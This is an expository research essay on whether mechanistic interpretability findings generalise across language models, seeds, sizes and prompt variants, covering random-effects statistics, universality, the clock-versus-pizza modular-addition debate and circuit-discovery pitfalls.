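After five successes out of five, nearly half of all models could still lack the mechanism. Bringing that share down to 5 percent takes 59 successes out of 59, and bringing it down to 1 percent takes 299 out of 299. Only testing every model in the population can bring it to zero. "Every model we tested has it" can therefore be true even if many untested models lack the mechanism.

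If a mechanism tends to be present in either all models in a family or none, ten models from one family count as one draw, and the bound goes back to 95 percent. Two models from each of five families would count as five draws.

### Studies that treat models as a sample

Some recent studies have begun to treat language models the way psychologists treat participants. This matters because a conclusion about LLMs in general can depend on a single model when the sample is small. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared humans with several language models on a test that required the correct forms of invented words. With all models included, humans did significantly better across all languages. But one of the models, BERT, scored near zero in every language. Without BERT, the difference between humans and models depended on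 the language.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models interpret conditional sentences. It counts each model as one participant, which avoids treating thousands of answers from one model as thousands of independent subjects. But it also pools models with humans and assumes the same spread for both, though models that share training data may vary less than people do.

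*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its six models as "a sample from a broader population of architectures". Its main analysis treats the six as fixed, and the results hold in a second analysis that treats them as random. Differences between the models made up 36 percent of the variance that the other predictors left unexplained, but the paper warns that this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six models. With six cases of bell-shaped data, the true spread could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

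That check leaves a gap, because the analysis lets each model have its own overall error rate (a random intercept) but assumes that the experimental manipulation, a change in conversation memory, has the same effect in every model. Letting the effect vary between models as well requires a random slope. The title claims that memory changes the error rate in language models generally, so the analysis needs a random slope. In the study of ten independent models above, an analysis with random intercepts alone would give a standard error of about 1.2 points for the effect of the ablation, instead of 6.4, because it would ignore how much that effect varies between models.

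Other studies divide up the variation more finely. *DEPART* (2026) analyses 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, using a method from psycholinguistics, where Clark's argument had most influence. It includes a random term for each combination of benchmark and model, so that a model's unusually good performance on one benchmark doesn't count as general ability. It has no term for each combination of benchmark, model and language, because each has only one score and the term would be indistinguishable from noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) splits the variance of its scores among brands, languages, model providers and prompts. For a similar reason, it cautions that the remaining variance is not pure noise.

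Treating models as fixed can also be the right choice. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) sets out to compare particular search systems, so its analysis reasonably treats the systems as fixed and the datasets and queries as random. Its conclusions can therefore extend to new datasets of the same sort but not to new systems.

The same error can occur with languages instead of models. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) examines whether the match between language models and the human brain depends on how much languages differ in structure. It has many measurements but only three languages, English, Chinese and French, so there are at most three distances to compare. The paper acknowledges that ordinary p-values would overstate confidence because they are based on the number of participants, and it adds an analysis that resamples whole languages.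 But three languages leave little to resample, so the "Not Typology" in the title sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

### Models that nobody drew at random

The calculations above assume that models are drawn at random from a population, but as Trott pointed out, which models exist depends on research and commercial interests. A critic could conclude that a standard error "for models in general" is meaningless.

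The models aren't a random sample, but that doesn't help the broad claim. A standard error measures only the chance variation in which models get picked. A convenient choice of models, such as small open ones, can also bias the result in one direction, so the 6.4 points for ten unrelated models understates the possible error. Anyone who rejects the calculation because of how the models were chosen needs another reason to think the finding applies to the rest, such as a fact about how transformers work.

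The team could also get a true random sample by narrowing the population. Ten models trained from one recipe, each with a randomly chosen seed, would be a random sample of the models that recipe produces. The formulas would then hold for that population, but the claim would cover only that recipe.

A similar dispute about words followed Clark's paper. Experimenters usually choose their words by hand, so a random term for words assumes a random draw that never took place. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, argue that researchers who control the variation between items by matching or counterbalancing don't need separate analyses by subjects and by items. In a counterbalanced design every word appears in both conditions, so an easy word helps both conditions equally.

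The ablation experiment is already balanced in this way. Each prompt runs once with the heads on and once with them off, so a hard prompt can't create an effect just by being hard. The effect can still differ between short and long prompts, though, and it may vary just as much between models.

The objection does identify a real limit of random effects, because no statistical term can replace prompts or models that are missing from the data. If the team wrote only prompts on which it expected the heads to matter, the spread among those prompts is no evidence about kinds of prompt it never thought of. Yarkoni accepts this and notes that in most studies the neglected factors never vary, so their effects cannot be estimated.

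### Testing a theory instead of sampling

The psychologist Daniel Lakens rejects Yarkoni's starting point. Drawing on Karl Popper, he argues that scientists propose a general claim, deduce a prediction from it and test the prediction, rather than inferring the claim from a sample. If the prediction succeeds, the claim has survived for now, and nobody has generalised from the data. The team could defend its title by saying it had proposed that language models copy names with three heads, predicted that switching off three heads would lower the probability of the right name in Model A, and found that it did.

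Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, points out that deduction can only count against a theory, when a prediction fails, and even then an auxiliary assumption may be at fault. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory. In Yarkoni's example, if God loves us all, the sky should be blue, and the sky is blue, but it doesn't follow that God loves us all. A success supports a theory only with the further premise that the result would have been unlikely if the theory were false. When the result is a p-value, checking that premise means asking which population the statistics describe and whether the theory is about the same one, so researchers still have to infer from sample to population.

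Yarkoni seems to be right about this, and Model A illustrates the problem. One theory is that all language models use three heads to copy names. Another is that Model A does and most others don't. Both predict the observed fall in Model A equally well, so the experiment can't favor either theory, however many prompts it uses, and only a test on another model can distinguish them.

Lakens argues that researchers try findings on new samples because this makes a test more severe, meaning more likely to expose a false claim. Yarkoni replies with his original point, that a test can't be severe unless its statistics match the claim. On either view, the team should repeat its experiment on a second model, preferably from a different family, where a false generalisation is more likely to fail.

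*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a published commentary on Yarkoni's article, raises a stronger objection, which is that nobody can define the full set of procedures that would count as measuring a psychological concept. This weakens the bottom row of Yarkoni's table, because it is unclear which set of procedures the 0.5 describes the spread across. It weakens the calculations for language models less, since a team can name a population such as "open transformers released before a certain date" and list its members. But if a claim includes models nobody has built yet, the problem is as bad as in psychology.

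How much harm the fallacy has done is uncertain. Yarkoni cites research suggesting that false-positive rates in many psychology studies could easily exceed 60 percent, but that figure depends on assumptions about how much stimuli vary. Yarkoni's preprint says that "most" inferential tests in psychology fail to match the claims they support, while the abstract of the published version, *The generalizability crisis* (2020), says only that "many" do. Clark thought that the fallacy had probably not been disastrous, because experienced researchers in the older areas had learned which findings would hold with a new set of words. Interpretability researchers have had much less time to learn which of their findings hold for other models.

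## Testing whether other models share a mechanism

Researchers who expect a mechanism to recur in other models usually appeal to the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers, states the hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture.

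Olah and colleagues had found neurons that respond to curves in four image networks with different designs. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and the hypothesis speculative. For better evidence, they wrote, researchers would have to show that the same features form in many models, and not just correlated ones, since a fur detector and a dog detector respond to many of the same pictures. For circuits, researchers would also have to show that the same pattern of connections links those features in each model.

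The hypothesis now has two versions. Under weak universality, models converge on the same algorithm but may represent it differently inside. Under strong universality, the details match as well. Barez and colleagues cite recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as support for the weak version, but only the strong version would make it easy to carry detailed findings from one model to another. If only the weak version is true, other models may copy names much as Model A does, yet have no counterpart to any one of its three heads.

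### What would count as the same mechanism

Head numbers don't carry over between models, since anyone could swap two heads within a layer without changing what the network does. Trott therefore asks what else could match, and borrows an answer from neuroscience, where researchers identify the same type of cell in different brains by what it does, when it is active and what it connects to. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. Applied to the name-copying heads, they would give claims like these:

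| What matches | Example claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model tested has heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. |
| Development | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Position | These heads lie about two thirds of the way through the layers. |
| Relations | These heads depend on earlier heads that detect which name occurs twice. |
| Configuration | The parameters of these heads lie in the same region of the space of possible parameters. |

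Trott regards only the match in function as necessary. The other matches make it more plausible that two circuits are the same, and a mismatch can also be informative, for example if heads with the same function appear later in small models than in large ones. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, are one of the better candidates for a shared mechanism. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, always working with a head that attends to the previous token.

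### What happens when only the seed changes

Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and followed each model through 16 snapshots saved during training. Trott gave the models ten English stories and computed, for each head h and each sentence of n tokens, the average weight that a token placed on the one before it:

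R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

A_h(i, i − 1) is head h's attention weight from token i to token i − 1, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

Heads with high scores appeared at about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Trott plotted each model's highest score against training time, and the curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the layers matched even less well between sizes. Using a different measure of previous-token attention also changed the results on position, but not those on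 timing.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The shared onset near step 1,000 is better evidence. More seriously, as Trott acknowledges, the experiment measured only where the heads attend. It did not switch them off to see what they contribute to the output, so it did not test whether they match in function, which is the only match Trott considers necessary.

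Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head instead of one type. They trained each of 26 small model designs from different seeds, 50 times for models with two to eight layers and five times for models the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of another for the head with the most similar attention pattern, and averaged the similarity over 100 prompts and all the retrained models. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated heads would have a similarity above zero, and an average of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the heads in layer 5 recur.

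Some of the other results are relevant to Model A. Similarity between seeds dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so heads that match on short prompts may not match on long ones. Replacing Adam, a common rule for updating parameters during training, with a variant called AdamW made heads more alike across seeds. This effect appeared mainly in the deeper models, and the switch barely affected how well they predicted text. Two training recipes can therefore produce models that predict text about equally well but differ in how reliably they produce the same heads.

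Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each token carries through the layers, was more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the two with different indices, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a possible explanation, which is that models trained from different seeds learn the same features but represent them in different directions, and rotating one model's whole space lines it up with the other's. It predicts that, after this rotation, tools that read or change a model's overall activity will transfer better between seeds than tools that ablate individual components. Its data fit the prediction, but they come only from a two-layer transformer and a 70-million-parameter Pythia. If the prediction holds more widely, the team behind Model A has chosen one of the harder kinds of finding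 to transfer.

Seeds can differ in behaviour too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. The seeds grew more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, and after that the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest models ended up about as different as they had been before training, although each had steadily improved at predicting text. Seeds disagreed most about rare words and about content words such as nouns, and least about words that the context made nearly certain. A name in the team's prompts is a fairly rare noun that the context makes predictable, so these results don't show whether other seeds would behave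 like Model A on the task.

### The clock and the pizza

The most closely studied dispute about whether networks share a mechanism concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and researchers can check every possible input, since a modulus of 59 gives only 3,481.

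Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers add two numbers a and b modulo p:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. The network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and a similar one for the sine.
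3. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

A network does this on several circles with different frequencies and adds up the scores, so the right answer scores clearly higher than the others. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing individual frequencies and observing the effect. Researchers now call this algorithm the clock.

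Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then changed the architecture slightly. They trained one network with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. The clock has to multiply two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible because its weights depend on the input. The constant-attention network also placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but it appeared to use different steps after that, taking the midpoint between the two numbers and finding which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint was on.

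On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 1 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and so does the midpoint between 10 and 3. The midpoint between 6 and 7 lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 12. Each possible sum has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the pizza. Its score for an answer c is

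|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1, which are neighbours, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, it is zero, and the circle gives no information about their sum. Other circles with different frequencies have to supply that information.

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the right answer should depend on the distance between a and b in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. On a scale where 0 means that the score depends only on this distance and values near 1 mean that it hardly matters, the network with constant attention measured 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. On single circles, the pizza formula also explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's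 outputs, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and a few didn't use circles at all.

By this evidence, the claim that "networks add with the clock algorithm" was false, and it had failed after a single architectural setting was changed. A similar reversal happened with networks trained to combine rearrangements of five or six objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had built on the clock algorithm to study universality across a wider class of such operations, but *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found that networks trained on rearrangements sort them into cosets, which are regular, equally sized subsets, and use those to find the answer. The paper warns that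 more than one theory can fit the same observations, even in a network this small.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single abstract algorithm. An abstract algorithm fixes the strategy but leaves the details open. For example, two programs can search a map in the same order but store the visited places differently.

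Their template resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, but McCracken and colleagues found that neurons do something close to it. Each neuron responds to numbers that are near one another on its circle. The right answer is in the groups picked out on every circle, and a wrong answer is usually in only some of them. Networks with ordinary attention, constant attention and no attention all fit this description, and so do the cosets found for rearrangements.

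McCracken and colleagues derive a prediction from this general description. The number of frequencies that a network needs for a clear answer should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. Raising the modulus from 59 to 3,481 (59 squared) only doubles the logarithm, whereas a network that used every available frequency would go from 29 frequencies to 1,740. They trained networks over a wide range of moduli, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. The exceptions were the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned placement of the numbers, which used every frequency. McCracken and colleagues say that they can't explain why adding a layer changes this.

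In December 2025, largely the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), denying that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They grouped the neurons in the first layer by frequency and plotted each group's joint activity for all inputs. The points formed the same filled disc with ordinary attention as with constant attention, even in the original models that Zhong and colleagues had released. Activity in both was strongest when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza algorithm. They concluded from hundreds of trained networks that the clock algorithm, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

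This doesn't fully explain away the earlier measurements. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at the networks' final scores, and the later paper mainly at the first layer, so the two kinds of network may still differ in what they do after the first layer. The agreement between the May and December papers is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

One design behaved differently. When a network received its two inputs side by side instead of added together, its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a projection of the torus, roughly as a shadow is a projection of a solid object, and suggest that universality may mean learning either one shape or a projection of it. For three of their four designs, finding one of these shapes is less informative than it seems, because the first layer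 can only rescale and add its inputs. Once the numbers are on circles, the result has to be a projection of the torus. The more informative finding is that the network with ordinary attention formed a disc even though it could have multiplied its inputs, as the clock requires.

Sometimes two mechanisms look different only because of how they were analyzed. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messier algorithm than those that add, with every frequency present at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been looking for frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the multiplication networks also use a few clean frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic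 Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic features combined by trigonometric identities in a very different kind of model, an image generator trained to add.

### Choosing a level that can still fail

Hu and colleagues propose as a general principle that an explanation can hold at a higher level while the components underneath change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size, although different heads carried it out. They also cite sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features. Individual features often differ between runs, but the wider spaces that groups of features occupy tend to recur. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a finding was described at the right level when it fails to recur in a new model.

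The risk is that a team can keep moving to a higher level until nothing could contradict it. The name-copying claim shows how this would happen:

| Claim about other transformers | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Head 7 in layer 9 copies the name. | A model whose heads are in a different order |
| Three heads copy the name. | A model that uses one head, or ten |
| A few heads in the later layers copy the name. | A model that uses dozens of heads, or early ones |
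| Attention heads bring the name to the end of the sentence. | Nothing, because no other part can move it there |

The last claim is true of every standard transformer by design, so confirming it in fifty models would add no information. The third claim seems the most useful, provided the team defines "a few" and "later" before it looks at another model.

Researchers can check in several ways that a general claim is still informative. One is to derive a number from it, as McCracken and colleagues did with the count of frequencies. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies a stricter test by using its explanation to prove a minimum level of performance for the network. An explanation that leaves out too much can't guarantee a useful minimum. Researchers can also judge whether a score is high by comparing it with the score of something that should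 not share the mechanism. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how far the representations in each of 162 trained image models recur in the others, and found an average of 0.196. A representation built directly from the pixels scored 0.031, so the models share much more than the contents of the pictures.

### Seeds, then sizes, then families

A team that only wants to know whether a broad title is false can go straight to a model from another family. If the claim fails there, though, the team won't know which of many differences was responsible. To find out how far a claim reaches, it is better to start with the smallest change and work outwards:

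| Test | If the mechanism recurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on the same model | The result is stable for this model | The finding may come from the search method |
| Other seeds | The training recipe tends to produce the mechanism | The claim covers only the original trained model |
| Other sizes | The claim covers the range of sizes tested | The claim has a boundary somewhere between the sizes that passed and those that failed |
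| Other families | The claim covers the families tested | The claim covers the original family, and the cause of the failure is unknown |

The first test is whether repeated searches of the same model find the same circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a popular automated search can find substantially different circuits in the same model from the same data. The paper's own method was much more consistent, with any two runs typically producing circuits that shared about 97 percent of their combined components. If two searches of Model A find different circuits, then finding a different circuit in another model doesn't show that the two models use different mechanisms.

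The word "seed" can also make it unclear which test a study ran. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports high overlap across three random seeds, but these seeds controlled the search for the circuit, and the paper did not train new models for the comparison. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares seeds of the sparse autoencoder. About 92 percent of features recurred between seeds when the autoencoder had 512 features, but only 55 percent when it had 32,768. Both are useful checks on a method, but neither tests whether a newly trained model would have the same mechanism.

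Once the search is reliable, the team should write down what will count as a match. For example, it might require that some set of at most five heads lowers the probability of the right name by at least 30 points. It should run the full search in each new model, not just ablate the heads that look like Model A's. It should leave out models that can't do the task, since the team can't learn how names get copied from a model that never copies them.

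Few developers release several seeds of one model. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as open suites that researchers can use, and a team can retrain a small enough model with new seeds. If the mechanism recurs in every seed, the team may attribute it to the training recipe, with a margin of error that depends on how many seeds it tried. A mixed result is worth reporting as a share, such as six seeds out of ten.

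Models of different sizes within one suite share the same training text, but they differ in the number of layers and usually the number of heads. Three heads are about 2 percent of the 144 in GPT-2 small, but 2 percent of a model with 24 layers of 16 heads would be eight heads. The team has to say in advance whether it expects the same number or the same share, or it could count either result as a success. A result that holds from 70 million to 410 million parameters is also still untested at 70 billion. A steady trend, like the slightly earlier onset that Trott found in larger models, gives some reason to extrapolate slightly beyond the tested range, but not by a factor of a hundred.

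A mechanism that recurs across model families has survived simultaneous changes in architecture, data and training method. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) tested for this in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They gave the models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and looked for a layer that represents whether the condition is true rather than which word comes next. To separate the two, they also used prompts with the rule reversed, so that a true condition led to "cat". They then patched activations one layer at a time and checked whether the answer followed the condition or the word.

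Thavarasa and Sukumar had set the thresholds for success beforehand, and 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language passed. The other scored 0.57 and needed 0.6. They attribute this to their rule for choosing the layer, but still report it as a miss. The layers they found were between 56 and 75 percent of the way through each model, so the models matched in relative position but not in layer number. The results were weaker for the step that turns the condition into a word. In each model they found a direction that switched between "dog" and "cat", but it had almost no effect on a new pair of words.

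Their result supports a claim about one part of the mechanism in three named models from two families. If the Model A team found two copying heads in a Pythia model and five in a Qwen model, all late in the network, it could say that a few late heads copy names in all three models. It would have to remove "three" from its title, though, because the number of heads differs between models.

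## Testing whether a mechanism holds beyond the dataset it was found on

A mechanism found on one set of prompts may not hold on other prompts for the same task, even in the same model. The usual way of finding circuits can't reveal this because it averages over prompts. Researchers score every connection between the model's components on each prompt by estimating how much worse the answer would be if they disabled that connection. They then average each connection's scores over the dataset, rank the connections, and keep just enough of the top ones to reach a target faithfulness, usually at least 0.8.

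Suppose a model handles half of the prompts through connection A and the other half through connection B. Each connection scores 1 on its own half and 0 on the other, so both average 0.5. A connection C that scores 0.5 on every prompt has the same average, so all three rank equally, and the search returns one circuit containing all of them. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that no step in this procedure checks whether the model processes all the prompts the same way, and that the procedure couldn't return two circuits if the model didn't.

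### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues first tried a dataset they knew to be mixed. They gave Llama-3.1-8B additions such as "10 + 50 =" and a box task, in which the model reads what several boxes contain and then answers a question about one of them. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5 percent of the model's connections each time.

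| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative value means that the circuit did worse than the model with everything ablated. Each task's own circuit was useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98 percent also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits, and most of those appeared in only one. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily miss this and conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for addition and boxes.

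The mixture doesn't have to be even. When name prompts made up 30 percent of a dataset for GPT-2 small, the resulting circuit was 88 percent as faithful on those prompts as a circuit found on name prompts alone.

How often this happens depends on the scoring method. With a cruder method, Rai and colleagues saw the same effect in seven of nine task pairs. Addition and boxes was one of the exceptions, with the mixed circuit scoring 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. So they claim only that a search can merge two mechanisms without the faithfulness score showing it.

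### Variants of the same task

Few researchers would mix addition with boxes by accident, but a dataset for one task might also contain prompts that the model handles differently. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the number of people or boxes, the word order, the position of the item asked about, or the labels ("Person X" in place of a name), and compared only variants that differed in one such respect. They used 600 prompts per variant to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, they calculated

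shortfall = f(Cᵢ on j) subtracted from f(Cⱼ on j)

where f is faithfulness and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on the two variants. Both scores come from the same test prompts, so the shortfall measures how much worse the foreign circuit is than the variant's own.

With only 200 test prompts, some shortfall will arise by chance. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples of 200 prompts from a variant's test set, with repeats allowed, and compared the scores of the variant's own circuit on each. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the difference that only 5 percent of pairs exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 points, where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

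They also excluded one pair because its floor was about 122 points. The full model scored barely better than the fully ablated model on one of the pair's variants, so the faithfulness formula divided by almost zero.

Of the 136 remaining pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Four of the seven involved the name task. Replacing names with letter labels caused failures in both directions in all three models tested, so the team behind Model A has reason to check whether its three heads copy anything other than names.

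The largest drops came from changing the position of the item asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93, but 0.93 is the eighth-box circuit's score on those questions. The full results show that the first-box circuit scored 0.80 on its own questions, so it lost 0.53. The eighth-box circuit transferred to first-box questions without any loss.

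Rai and colleagues suggest that in such one-way cases, one mechanism includes the other or the two partly overlap. Alternatively, the search may have returned a poor circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scored only 0.41 on three-box lists, while the circuits found on the six other list lengths all scored at least 0.82 on them. The three-box circuit failed on all six other lengths, so it accounts for six of the 86 one-way results. The noise floor doesn't rule out this problem, because it covers random variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit.

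The seven pairs of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task, but even these variants probably share much of their mechanism. When tested on the other variant, the circuits still had a faithfulness of 0.39 to 0.96, far above what the addition and box circuits scored on each other's task. The 0.96 counted as a failure only because the variant's own circuit scored 1.08.

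As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups with similar connection scores before averaging, then finding one circuit per group. With the right number of groups, this method largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Circuits that differ but do the same job

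Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer different mechanisms from circuits that merely look different. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of prompt templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them. The paper concludes that different templates trigger different circuits. That may be correct, but low overlap alone doesn't show that the circuits compute different things.

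Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. The researchers could therefore vary how common the words were in the training text while keeping the task the same. They drew three fresh sets of prompts for each of four frequency bands and a natural mixture, and searched five Pythia models with each set, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tries removing connections one by one and discards those whose removal barely changes the output.

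The circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, rare words produced larger circuits than common words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections, on average, than two from different bands. In the largest model, only 27 percent of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74 percent in the smallest.

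The specialisation largely disappeared when Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on one another's prompts. They took the connections found in only one condition and added them to those found in all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition where they had found the extra connections and by 73.3 points on the others. Most of the supposedly specific connections were also unstable, with 87 to 93 percent appearing in only one of three searches on the same kind of prompt.

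The connections found in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core that recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. When the core was limited to connections found in all five conditions, it recovered only 14 to 71 percent, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Makou and colleagues' explanation is that a model often has several routes that do the same job, and small differences between prompts determine which of them the search keeps.

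They also ran a test that didn't depend on any circuit. They patched the internal state from the end of one prompt into another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In models above 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

### How extra connections inflate the score

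Many studies would have missed this pattern because they test circuits more loosely. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, they keep all of that head's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. For the connections found in all five conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12 to about 97 percent.

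A team using the looser test would therefore have judged a badly incomplete circuit almost perfect. The team could make the same mistake when testing transfer, because two circuits that include different connections from the same heads become nearly identical when the test keeps all of those heads' connections.

### Whether the test could have found a difference

Makou and colleagues' main result is negative, so it is informative only if their tests would have detected different mechanisms. They checked this with a positive control, a case where researchers already know the effect is present.

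Researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt signalled which one applied. Under one rule the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the upper three layers ruined copying but not the memorised answers. Disabling the feed-forward blocks in those layers, which process each token separately, had the opposite effect. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

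The same search and transfer tests then found the difference in all six models, by criteria set in advance. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas in the frequency experiment, connections specific to one condition had helped the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as they helped their own.

This control shows that the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but it is an easy case because the models were tiny and Makou and colleagues excluded the one in which the two rules weren't cleanly separated. The control doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts, as some of Rai and colleagues' variants seem to do.

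A negative result also needs an estimate of the smallest effect that the test could have detected. For n paired comparisons whose differences have standard deviation s, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about

2.5 × s/√n

The 2.5 is the sum of 1.64, for the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance. Makou and colleagues had 15 comparisons per model, with standard deviations of 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, so the formula gives 1.2 to 2.5 points. Their own slightly more careful calculation gives 1.3 to 2.6. They call this a nominal estimate because the 15 comparisons came from only three draws of prompts and weren't independent.

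The test did find a small, statistically significant difference in all five models. Connections specific to one condition helped that condition 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, because the difference vanished when they set disabled connections to zero. But zeroing reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, which left little to compare. When they used average values instead, the difference in those three models was about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A slight specialisation by word frequency is therefore still possible.

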